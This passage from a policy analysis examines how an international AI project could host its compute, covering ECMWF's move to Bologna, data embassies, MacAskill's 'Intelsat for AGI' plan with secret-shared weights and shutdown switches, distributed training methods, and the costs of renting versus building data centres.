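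A host that may not enter a data centre can still cut off its electricity, so the German agreement also commits Germany to supplying the site and, if supplies run short, to giving it the same priority as the highest federal authorities. The centre may encrypt its communications. Germany cannot end the agreement on its own while it remains a party to the Convention.

But the Protocol has a large gap. Article 21 preserves each member's right to take "all precautionary measures necessary" for its security. This exception has presumably mattered little for weather forecasts, but a host could use it to justify almost any interference with an AI model that had military uses. An AI treaty would need a much narrower clause, perhaps one that let the host pause a run after telling the other members, but not copy anything.

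Enforcement would also be too slow. An arbitration panel can make binding decisions, but the parties have up to four months to choose its three members. The 73-day South Korean training run would have finished by then. The centre's rule on waiving immunity is also risky to copy. If someone asks the centre to waive its immunity in a court case and it doesn't refuse within fifteen days, it loses its immunity in that case.

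None of this binds states outside the treaty. The International Criminal Court has similar immunities in the Netherlands, but they did not protect its prosecutor from American sanctions.

### How Bologna won the data centre

The centre wanted its next supercomputer to have about ten times the capacity of the old one. Part of the increase had to come from extra processors, but the Reading site, with 5.6 megawatts of power, had no room for them. Britain, which had provided the headquarters rent-free for forty years, proposed other sites in 2015. The Council found them technically and financially inadequate, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Ratifica ed esecuzione dell'Accordo* (2017), the Italian bill to ratify the eventual agreement.

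The centre then invited all its members to compete and received seven bids (ECMWF, 2017). The Italian bill names only Italy, Iceland, Finland, Luxembourg and Britain, so some countries may have offered more than one site. An independent panel recommended Italy. The Council kept the Finnish site, Kajaani, as a fallback until it had a final text from Italy, which must have helped in the negotiations.

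Italy offered to convert a former tobacco factory and lend it to the centre free of charge. The site has 10 megawatts of power, with the option of 20, and the centre can claim more space there until 2033. The Italian state set aside €52 million for the bid and the construction. It also promised the centre €4 million a year from 2019, and the region €250,000 a year for maintenance. The members share the cost of the supercomputer, and the centre valued its first four-year contract with Atos at over €80 million.

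The resolution approving the choice of Bologna (ECMWF, 2017) invokes a part of the Convention that requires unanimity, so Britain could have vetoed moving the data centre out of its territory. It did not, but an AI project would be unwise to give a host this power. The host would have the most to lose from a move, and the other members might want one because they no longer trusted the host.

The table shows how long the move took. The bidding date comes from Comune di Bologna (2017), and most of the dates for the building come from *ECMWF's new data centre in Italy*, by Dell'Acqua, Thomas and colleagues.

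| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The centre invites bids |
| 22 June 2017 | The Council chooses Bologna |
| December 2018 | Builders start work |
| June 2021 | The region hands over part of the site |
| 14 September 2021 | Formal opening |
| 29 April 2022 | Full handover |
| 18 October 2022 | Forecasts switch to Bologna |

Italy had planned to finish the building by mid-2019, but the full handover came almost three years late, partly because of the pandemic. The first forecast came five years and four months after the decision. That wait was tolerable for a weather centre but would be too long for an AI project. If spending on the leading cluster's hardware kept growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, a budget that matched it on the day of the decision would be about a thirtieth of what was needed when the site opened.

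### Moving without missing a forecast

The centre avoided a gap in its forecasts by running both sites at once. The new machine in Bologna produced a full parallel set while the old Cray in Reading still supplied the official one. After the switch on 18 October, the centre kept the Cray available until the end of the month.

The archive was harder to move because it was on physical tapes. ECMWF's *Transition plan* provided for a temporary archive containing everything the forecasts needed. Staff would rehearse by blocking access to the main archive, at first for 12 hours and later for up to a week, to see whether anything essential was missing. Lorries then carried almost 30,000 tapes and 150 servers to Italy. DellAcqua, Fuentes and colleagues report in *One year of operational service in Bologna* that critical services could store and retrieve data throughout, although there were some stability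 problems in the first year.

Training is easier to move in one respect, since a run can stop at a checkpoint and continue elsewhere. The project would not need to run two clusters in parallel, but the second would have to be ready. The centre installed its new machine months before it gave up the old one. The project could rehearse a move inexpensively by blocking access to its main site for a day and trying to restart from the copies it kept in another country.

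### Britain leaves the EU but stays in the centre

Brexit did not affect Britain's membership of the centre or its position as host of the headquarters, because neither depended on the EU. But the EU also pays the centre to run climate and atmosphere services for Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, and Brexit would leave the centre's headquarters outside the EU.

ECMWF (2021) states that it decided to open new facilities inside the EU because Britain had decided to leave. The member states competed again to host them, and Germany won. The Bonn office opened in September 2021, one day before the Bologna data centre, and ECMWF now signs Copernicus contracts through Bonn. Germany is building a rent-free campus there for up to 360 staff and hopes to hand it over in spring 2027. ECMWF kept both its British host and its EU work, but its staff are now split between sites.

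Britain had much less choice in the Galileo satellite navigation programme, which belongs to the EU. Galileo's security monitoring centre watches for threats to the system and manages access to an encrypted signal for governments. Its main site is near Paris, and its backup was in Swanwick, in southern England. In January 2018, more than a year before Britain was due to leave the EU, the European Commission decided to move the backup to a site near Madrid. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, by its own government's estimate, but as a non-member it could no longer take part fully in the most secret work. Because the programme had two security sites from the start, it could replace one without depending on Britain's goodwill.

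A shared AI project would be better off with its own treaty, as the weather centre has, so that a dispute over trade or migration does not automatically remove a host. Its own treaty would not be enough if the project also used EU money. EuroHPC, for example, wants gigafactory machines to stay in the EU, so a country that left the Union could remain a member of the AI project but become an unsuitable host. Members should therefore check which outside funding and security agreements each site depends on.

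The host might also leave the project. Under the weather centre's Convention, withdrawal takes effect at the end of the second financial year after the year in which a state gives notice. A state that gave notice in March 2027 would remain a member until the end of 2029, which would leave enough time to finish several training runs and move the machines. It would still have to pay its share of earlier commitments and would lose its claim to the centre's assets. If the centre lost property on that state's territory, the state would have to compensate it, unless the two agreed that the centre could keep using the property.

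These are good rules to copy, but compensation should cover the wait for replacements as well as the hardware. An AI project that lost its cluster would probably suffer more from the delay than from the cost of the chips.

The Convention also limits how much one departure can cost the other members. If their contributions would rise by a fifth or more, the centre dissolves unless the Council decides otherwise. A departure has this effect when the leaver was paying at least a sixth of the budget, or 16.67%. Britain's share on the original scale was just below that, at 16.66%. An AI project with only five or six members could easily have several with shares that large, and would need a plan for continuing if one of them left.

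### Why a weather computer is easier to protect

No host seems to have raided the centre or seized its machines, but hosts have had little reason to. The Convention requires the centre to publish its results as a general rule, and members receive the forecasts anyway, so a host would gain almost nothing by stealing them and would damage its own forecasts by stopping the computer. The weights of an advanced AI model would be far more tempting, and a host might copy them secretly without ever having to explain itself to the other members. The centre's good record is therefore only weak evidence that treaty immunity would protect an AI project.

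Bologna is also smaller than a frontier AI cluster. At the ratio of power to chips in the gigafactory tender, its 10 megawatts could support the equivalent of about 6,000 H100s. That would be enough for the South Korean run, but 10 megawatts is 8% of the power of a medium gigafactory and 1% of the power planned for Stargate UAE. Italy was able to lend the weather centre a disused factory, whereas the host of a frontier cluster might have to provide a power station and would probably expect more influence in return.

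Immunity also does not physically keep anyone out. The Council planned for up to 20 of the centre's own staff in Bologna, and the region provides general security for the campus. Italian soldiers could take the building within minutes. Italy would then be openly breaking a promise to more than twenty states, many of them its allies and main trading partners, which is a strong deterrent in peacetime. The deterrent is weaker against a secret visit by technicians with an interposer, because they might hope that nobody would find out. To protect against such a visit, the project would need its own guards and inspectors, and checkpoints in other member states, whether or not it also shared control among several hosts.

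### Data embassies

When the host is not a member, the closest arrangement is a data embassy, a set of servers that one state keeps in another under treaty immunity. Estonia agreed the first one with Luxembourg in June 2017. Estonia had suffered large cyberattacks ten years earlier and worried that an invasion could destroy its public records, many of which exist only digitally. It now keeps copies of important records, such as the land and population registers, on its own servers in a data centre run by the Luxembourg government.

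Luxembourg may not enter the Estonian area without permission, and may not search or seize the equipment. The two governments wrote a separate treaty because it was doubtful whether the ordinary law on embassies, which protects diplomatic missions, covered a room of servers.

A shared AI project could ask a non-member country with plentiful electricity for the same terms. Such a country might well agree, since Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments run data centres there under their own laws. A treaty on these terms would remove the host's legal right to demand data, which a cloud contract cannot do. The arrangement would work best if the project owned the chips and employed the operators. If it rented them from an American company, the United States could still give that company orders.

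Estonia's arrangement is also easier to honour than an AI project's would be. Luxembourg hosts backup copies, which Estonia can encrypt, while a training cluster has to work on readable weights for months. Estonia has other copies at home, so it would lose little if Luxembourg switched the servers off in peacetime, whereas a training project would lose the machines it was using. Luxembourg also has little to gain from breaking its promise to a fellow member of the EU and NATO. A host outside the AI project might have more to gain, and it would not depend on the model's success unless the members offered it a share of the computing time or a copy of the finished model.

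## Spreading one project over several countries: the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

Treaty immunity gives a host state good reasons not to seize a shared computer, but the host could still do it. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an international AI project designed to make seizure less rewarding. The project would spread its data centres over several countries, give the founding states switches to shut the centres down, and encrypt the model so that no state could unlock it alone. Unlike the Blueprint's partnership of bridge powers, it would include the United States, the host that MacAskill worries about most.

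### A project with the United States as a member

The plan appears in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. MacAskill models the plan on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The United States led Intelsat, as it would lead the AGI project.

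The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other states could buy shares and votes, and companies could buy shares without votes. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission.

The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US could block any of these decisions but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

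Half the computing capacity would be in the United States, because MacAskill thinks this would make the US more willing to join and because electricity there is cheaper and easier to expand. The other half would be in other founding states. The leaders of all the founding states would have access to the shutdown switches, and the project would unlock the weights only if two-thirds of the founding states agreed.

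MacAskill presents all this as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He adds in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that he has become more hesitant about such a project and that the US might well refuse the switches.

The draft treaty in the appendix specifies where the computers would be located but mentions neither the switches nor the divided weights. This may be an oversight in a rough draft, but because ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, the omission would let the US decide alone how the switches work and whether to repair a broken one.

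### How the United States could take over

Suppose the project finishes an extremely capable model and the American government decides to keep it for itself. Federal agents enter the American sites, send the foreign staff home and keep the computers running. The other founders could retaliate, for instance by withholding the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill lists this threat among the ways to persuade the US to join. But withholding the machines would take months or years to do much harm, and a government that believed it had AGI might not expect to be vulnerable for that long.

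The government might not need to send agents. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the model (MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). If the contractor also ran the sites in Canada and Germany, an order like the one against Fable 5 could stop its work there too. Placing half the computers outside the US therefore protects the other founders only if local staff can run those sites without the contractor.

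### Dividing a key among nine founders

MacAskill suggests dividing the weights with Shamir's secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with an ordinary key and then divide the key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. Every founder could store a complete encrypted copy of the model.

It takes two points to fix a straight line, three to fix a parabola, and six to fix a curve whose formula goes up to x⁵. In this method, the key is the height of such a curve at x = 0, and each founder receives the curve's height at a different point.

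Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks five random numbers, say 2, 5, 1, 3 and 4, and uses them to write the formula

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 5x² + x³ + 3x⁴ + 4x⁵

It gives f(1) to the first founder, f(2) to the second and so on, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The nine shares are 0, 6, 2, 7, 1, 9, 9, 5 and 1. If the first six founders want to rebuild the key, they put their shares, s₁ to s₆, into this equation:

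key = 6s₁ − 15s₂ + 20s₃ − 15s₄ + 6s₅ − s₆

The result is 0 − 90 + 40 − 105 + 6 − 9 = −158. This is 7 more than −165, a multiple of 11, so the remainder is 7, which is the key. Any other group of six founders can recover the key the same way with different multipliers.

If only the first five cooperate, they can work out only that the key is 5 − s₆, again taken as a remainder. Each of the eleven possible values of the missing share would give a different key, so the five know no more about the key than an outsider does. A real key is a number nearly 80 digits long, and the computer divides by a prime number at least as large.

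This protects stored weights very well. A thief would need shares from six governments, and up to three founders could lose theirs without locking everyone out. However, the method treats all founders alike, so six of them could unlock the model without the United States, even though the voting rules let the US veto that decision. American negotiators would probably object, and might ask for a second key that only the US held.

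Divided keys protect the weights only until the founders unlock them. The host can then copy the weights from the running machines, and the founders cannot take the copy back by a later vote. During training, the weights in use are not locked, so the keys can protect only the checkpoints.

MacAskill worries most that the US would take over just after the project created AGI, when the finished model would still be on the machines. Divided keys would help only if the project erased the model from every machine and kept only encrypted copies until the founders voted. The other founders would then have to trust the host's claim that everything had been erased, or send inspectors to check.

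### Switches in a building that someone else controls

MacAskill does not specify how the shutdown switches would work. One possibility is a remote command that cuts the power or halts the chips. A host that controls the building could defeat it by unplugging a network cable or rewiring the power supply, and would have years to prepare.

Chips that needed a new permit from the founders every hour would be harder to defeat. A host that broke the agreement would get at most an hour of computing before it had to modify the chips or their internal software. That would be very difficult for most states, but perhaps not for the United States, which could try to order Nvidia to write software that ignored the permits.

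An hour would also be long enough to copy the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in under three minutes. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so its government could run the copy on other machines. A switch would do little to prevent this, but it would be more useful for stopping a training run that had become dangerous, and an attempt to disable it might at least warn the other founders.

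Switches also create a danger. If any founder could shut down every site, New Zealand could stop the whole project over a trade dispute, and so could a hacker who broke into New Zealand's system. The project could reduce this risk by dividing the shutdown command the same way as the key, so that a shutdown would need the agreement of any three founders. The US would then have to win over six of the other eight founders to prevent one.

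In a footnote, MacAskill offers a variant that he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only those, so none could stop the project alone. Germany would need no special device for chips on its own soil, because its staff could turn them off. But if its chips were in Texas, the American government could interfere with the device meant to destroy them.

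### The cost of synchronising after every step

Placing half the computers outside the US is the simplest of MacAskill's safeguards and the hardest for the American government to undo. But if sites in different countries can't work on the same model, the largest training run has to happen in one country, which under this plan would probably be the US.

Commercial developers have their own reasons to link distant sites. Limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026).

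When several sites train one model, each usually has a full copy of it and processes part of every batch. The sites average their adjustments to the weights before each new step, which keeps the copies identical but makes faster sites wait for the slowest one.

For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of adjustments at two bytes each comes to 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second. If a step takes ten seconds of computing, synchronising after every step lengthens each step to 170 seconds, and a 73-day run would last almost three and a half years. If the sites synchronise only once every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then spend 160 seconds sending, which adds 3.2%, or a little over two days, to the run.

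This calculation assumes two sites that can send to each other at full speed at the same time. It ignores the time a signal takes to travel, which is only about 0.03 seconds over 6,000 kilometres of fibre. It also assumes that the chips sit idle during the exchange and that the sites send every number at full precision, but newer methods avoid both. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometre link and found that sending 5 bits per number instead of 16 tripled the rate of updates. The biggest assumption is that a model trained with rare exchanges turns out as good as one trained in the ordinary way.

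A project could also keep synchronising at every step and buy a much faster connection. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would carry six petabits a second, 60,000 times as much as the link in the example. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, even for a model with 72 trillion weights. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia tested a similar approach in May 2025 with a model of 340 billion weights and two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

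Several of the founding countries in MacAskill's proposal are across an ocean from the United States, and network capacity is scarcer across oceans. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic can carry 200 terabits a second in total, and the project would need about a sixth of that to exchange a trillion adjustments in half a second.

### Training with rare exchanges

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. All sites start with the same weights. Each site trains alone for up to 500 steps on its own share of the data, then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, and the training program uses the average, along with momentum from earlier rounds, to update the shared model. Every site then continues from the updated model.

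Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that waiting 500 steps between exchanges reduced quality only slightly, but that adding sites reduces it more. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as training with 1.5 times less compute. If this held for a 73-day run, the project would need about 110 days to reach the same quality, a much larger delay than the 3% it spent on sending data.

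Google's more recent results are more encouraging. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the sites, which Google calls learners, no longer wait for one another. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever learners it can reach, merges them, and sends back the result while the learners keep computing. A learner that stops responding catches up when it returns. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares training across eight learners with ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights and finds similar scores at each size.

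The Google team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight learners, 88% of the available computing time went into useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips when some broke. A government's seizure of a data centre would affect the other sites much as a breakdown does, so a multinational project could benefit from the same design. However, the simulation covered random faults that were later repaired, not the permanent loss of half the machines. The central program would also need a backup in another country, which should be affordable because the program doesn't need AI chips.

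### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100 chips spread over several continents (three, according to The Decoder's headline, *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*). The chips computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for about 8, so they were computing roughly 82% of the time.

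It is hard to tell how much quality INTELLECT-1 lost, because there was no comparable run in a single place. According to *INTELLECT-1 Release*, the company had earlier trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on four groups of chips, and needed 20% more compute to match ordinary training.

Later runs were larger. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with 107 billion weights over a one-gigabit-a-second connection, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announced another run at the hundred-billion scale in 2026. Google used a smaller model but real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits a second. In the team's tests on Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

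In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and at least 70 did, though no more than 20 contributed to any round. Participants synchronised every 30 steps. Each sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the weights, shortened each change to two bits plus its position, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This reduced the exchange to about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing.

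On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 scored higher, at 84.3% to Covenant-72B's 80.6%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of distance, because the developers used different data and methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

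Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Covenant-72B needed roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. This is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. The gap reflects the participants' resources more than the method's limits, since they had perhaps a few hundred chips between them. Governments could put tens of thousands of chips at each end of a rented fibre. This would still be a technical risk, because the most careful comparisons only cover models of up to 9 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the trillion in the example.

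### How many sites to use

Macrocosmos points out that in most of these efforts, including INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every participant holds the full model. A project can therefore continue after losing a site, but each site it adds gives a thief another place to try to steal the model. MacAskill concedes that involving more actors could make security harder.

The table shows the trade-off for a 73-day run that loses one of several equal sites on day 40. It assumes that each site independently has a 5% chance of weight theft during the run. The 5% is invented for illustration.

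| Equal sites | Extra time after losing one | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As long as it takes to find new chips | 5% |
| 3 | About 17 days | 14% |
| 9 | About 4 days | 37% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few sites. With three sites instead of one, losing a site would delay the project by two or three weeks rather than possibly end it. Going from three to nine would shorten that delay by less than two weeks and more than double the risk of theft. Real sites would not be equally secure, and a thief would look for the weakest. How the chips are divided also matters. If the project had half its chips in the United States and lost them all on day 40, the remaining 33 days of work would take 66.

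Extra sites also endanger integrity, because each one contributes to the shared model. Covenant-72B used a program that tested whether sampled contributions improved the model's predictions, and penalised participants who seemed to be copying others. Such checks can catch a lazy or clumsy participant but would probably miss a backdoor.

A project can also split a model across sites, so that each site holds only some of the layers and passes its results to the site with the next ones. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis has trained a model with eight billion weights this way. A host that seized one site would get only a fragment of the model, even during training, when divided keys offer no protection. But training would need every fragment, so any host could stop it unless another site held the same layers.

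The better choice for availability is a full copy at each of two or three sites in different countries, with checkpoints at all of them. This would protect a run against a seizure, a power cut or a drone strike at any one site, but not against an American order to a contractor that ran all the sites.

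## Renting or building: the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre

A project that spreads its training over two or three countries still has to decide whether to rent computers or build its own sites. Renting provides chips sooner but leaves the project dependent on its provider, while building can take years. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a model of what a 100-megawatt AI data centre would be worth in each of ten countries. The model is designed for a company that sells computing, but with a few additions it can also give a rough estimate of what renting or building would cost a multinational project.

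### What the Carnegie model calculates

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates what the same data centre would be worth to a hyperscaler in Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. It assumes that the company funds the project from its own profits, fills the site with chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and replaces them every four years. For each country, the researchers add up twelve years of income and subtract the cost of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes. They then add the site's remaining value, set at eight times its average yearly earnings. They discount future amounts by about 6% a year. On this basis, the American site is worth about $10 billion.

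Income is the same everywhere in the model, so the countries differ only in cost and speed. Cheap land or labour makes little difference, because most of the construction budget goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same worldwide.

Speed varies much more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting from a project's approval to its first running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take two to three years. Each figure averages two plans, one in which the company runs gas turbines on the site until the grid connection is ready and one in which it waits for the grid. The American plans take 18 and 30 months, so a partnership that ruled out gas would probably wait longer than the averages suggest. The estimates leave out the search for a site and the early permits,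 and reaching full capacity takes about another year.

The American figure is the best supported. Epoch AI's data on 20 American sites gave averages of 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power. The researchers added five months to both, partly because queues for grid connections are growing. For the other countries, they had data on fewer projects and relied more on their own judgement.

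The table shows how much value the American site would lose if one thing changed.

| Change | Loss, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| The site opens a year late | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| State tax breaks end | 338 |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | 172 |
| The climate is hot, not cool | 60 |

A year's delay costs about 5.5% of the site's value, mainly because the income arrives later. The exact figure is unreliable. A six-month delay costs $353 million, so a full year should cost around $700 million. The model's estimate is lower because it discounts money in whole years, and pushing the chip purchase into the next year appears as a saving.

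The finding that delay costs more than expensive electricity holds mainly where electricity is cheap. British industrial electricity prices are about three times American prices. If doubling the American price costs $441 million, tripling it should cost about $880 million, as much as opening eighteen months late.

The UAE ranks first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany ranks last. The gaps are small enough that an extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

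### The Gulf war scenarios

That ranking does not account for the war in which Iran struck Amazon's data centres, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues add two scenarios. In a short war, the Emirati site opens six months late, everything except the computing equipment costs 10% more, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the total investment each year. The site is then worth 1.7% less than the American one. In a long war, the delay is a year, the extra cost is 20% and the insurance rate is 1%. The UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

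Even the worse scenario, a long war, seems mild. The researchers cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf had risen nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that is a yearly price, it is five times the rate in the long-war scenario. Neither scenario includes the destruction of the site.

### How a partnership differs from an investor

Phillips-Robins and colleagues worked mostly from public data, because companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves, and they trust the trends more than any single figure. Their 100-megawatt site is too small for frontier training. AI data centres first reached that size in mid-2024, and by March 2026 the largest was about ten times bigger. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that most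 costs grow in proportion to size, which seems reasonable. Their waiting times may not apply to larger sites, since a grid connection for a gigawatt is harder to get.

The bigger difference is the cost of a delay. A company that opens late earns its income later, while a partnership that sells nothing goes without computers. If the partnership rents computers in the meantime, each year of delay costs it a year's rent, which is about $2.4 billion at the model's prices and more than four times the company's loss.

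### Three ways to get the same computers

Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a chip rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time. A month has about 730 hours, so each chip earns 730 × 0.7 × $10, or $5,110 a month. They estimate that the whole site would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, which implies about 39,000 chips. Those chips would have roughly the computing power of a medium gigafactory at full size.

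The paper's appendix takes its construction costs from Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. The Carnegie model assumes that the site draws 1.15 watts for every watt that reaches the equipment, so 100 megawatts leaves 87 for the servers. The site would cost 87 × $44 million, or $3.8 billion, including $2.6 billion for equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports other estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

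At the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year costs about $66 million. Doubling that for more expensive countries and adding an allowance for staff and repairs gives a running cost of perhaps $200 million a year.

Suppose the partnership needs these computers for six years from the day it approves the project. The table compares a site that opens after 24 months with one that opens after 42, as in Germany. All figures are in billions of dollars and exclude interest.

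| Route | Site opens after 24 months | Site opens after 42 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rent throughout | 72 × 0.2 = 14.4 | 72 × 0.2 = 14.4 |
| Build and wait | 3.8 + (4 × 0.2) = 4.6 | 3.8 + (2.5 × 0.2) = 4.3 |
| Rent until the site opens | (24 × 0.2) + 4.6 = 9.4 | (42 × 0.2) + 4.3 = 12.7 |

Building and waiting is by far the cheapest option because it provides much less computing time. With the slower site, the partnership would have computers for only 30 of the 72 months. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow 64-fold before the partnership switched on its first chip.

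Renting until the site opens costs $4.8 billion if that takes 24 months, or $8.4 billion if it takes 42. After that, owning saves about $2.2 billion a year, so the savings cover the site's cost in about 21 months. The total bill would be somewhat higher, because a new site reaches full capacity gradually. If capacity grew evenly over the first year, the partnership would have to rent an average of half the capacity elsewhere that year, for another $1.2 billion.

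A partnership can also choose which member builds the data centre. Moving the site from a country where building one takes 42 months to a country where it takes 24 saves $3.3 billion, which is most of the cost of a second site.

### When renting is cheaper

These rents are rough upper figures. Ten dollars an hour is close to the on-demand price, which customers pay when they make no commitment, and large customers on multi-year contracts usually pay less. Rents also tend to fall as newer chips appear. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the site's monthly income could drop to tens of millions of dollars before its chips need replacing. A new project is also unlikely to need all 39,000 chips in its first month.

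On the other hand, the $200 million covers only the 70% of hours in which the chips are in use. A long training run needs them reserved around the clock, which at $10 an hour would cost about $286 million a month. A 30% discount for a long contract would reduce that to $200 million.

Rents also rose during 2026. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that the on-demand price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 28% between May and November, and the price of 24-month contracts rose 14%. The B200 rented for about $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the model's $10 still looks realistic for a customer without a contract.

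The next table changes one assumption at a time, again in billions of dollars over six years.

| Assumption | Rent throughout | Rent, then own after 24 months | Rent, then own after 42 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| $5 an hour | 7.2 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| $12 an hour | 17.3 | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| Chips in use 40% of the time | 8.2 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Chips in use all the time | 20.6 | 11.5 | 16.3 |
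| Chips last two years | 14.4 | 12.0 | 15.3 |

Owning costs the same as renting at about $4.80 an hour if the site opens after 24 months, and at about $7.20 if it takes 42 months. A good long-term rental contract could easily cost less than $7.20. Low use also favours renting, because an idle chip costs its owner almost as much as a busy one, while an on-demand customer can stop paying.

If chips last only two years, the owner has to buy a second set of equipment for $2.6 billion. Counting that full price slightly overstates the slower site's cost, because its second set would be only six months old at the end of the period. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year if the equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

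So a partnership that can open a site in two years and keep it busy should probably own it. If the site takes three and a half years, the choice depends on what contract the partnership can get, and the case for owning has to depend more on security.

### What the sum leaves out

Renting is more flexible, because the members can stop if they quarrel or the first model fails, whereas an owner is left with a building and ageing chips. But a partnership that wants this freedom must give up the discount for a long contract, and it may not find 39,000 connected chips to rent on demand. CNAS (2026) warns that chip manufacturing is becoming a binding constraint on new AI computing, which would also delay a partnership that wanted to buy its own chips.

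A renter can switch to newer chips when its contract ends, while an owner has to buy them. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn expects data centres with Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The owner also needs engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips running, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn of a possible shortage.

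The longer a project rents, the harder it becomes to leave the provider, because engineers adapt the training code to that provider's network, storage and scheduling software. If they used chips designed by Google or Amazon, they would also have to rewrite parts of the code for Nvidia's. Copying the checkpoints and data takes hours, but after 42 months of renting, the whole move to the new site could take months of work. The project can make the move easier by renting the same kind of chips it plans to buy and by regularly running small jobs with a second provider.

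### Hosting data centres in return for models

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, thinks mid-sized states should try a different bargain before they build their own model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he defends "compute-for-access", in which a state helps an American AI company quickly build a data centre on its soil, at the company's expense. In return, the company guarantees the state's market the same models it sells to American customers. The state gets no computers of its own to train on, but it avoids the cost of a joint project.

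Leicht expects companies to be interested because they are short of computing power for inference and face growing opposition to data centres at home. The host would have to offer about a gigawatt within one to two years. Few could do so by Carnegie's estimates, which say that Britain, South Korea and Germany would need 34 to 42 months to switch on the first chips at a 100-megawatt site.

Leicht would rather see states sign with companies than with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into a deal. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble when American negotiators brought up food safety standards. A company with billions invested in the host country would also have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions on that country.

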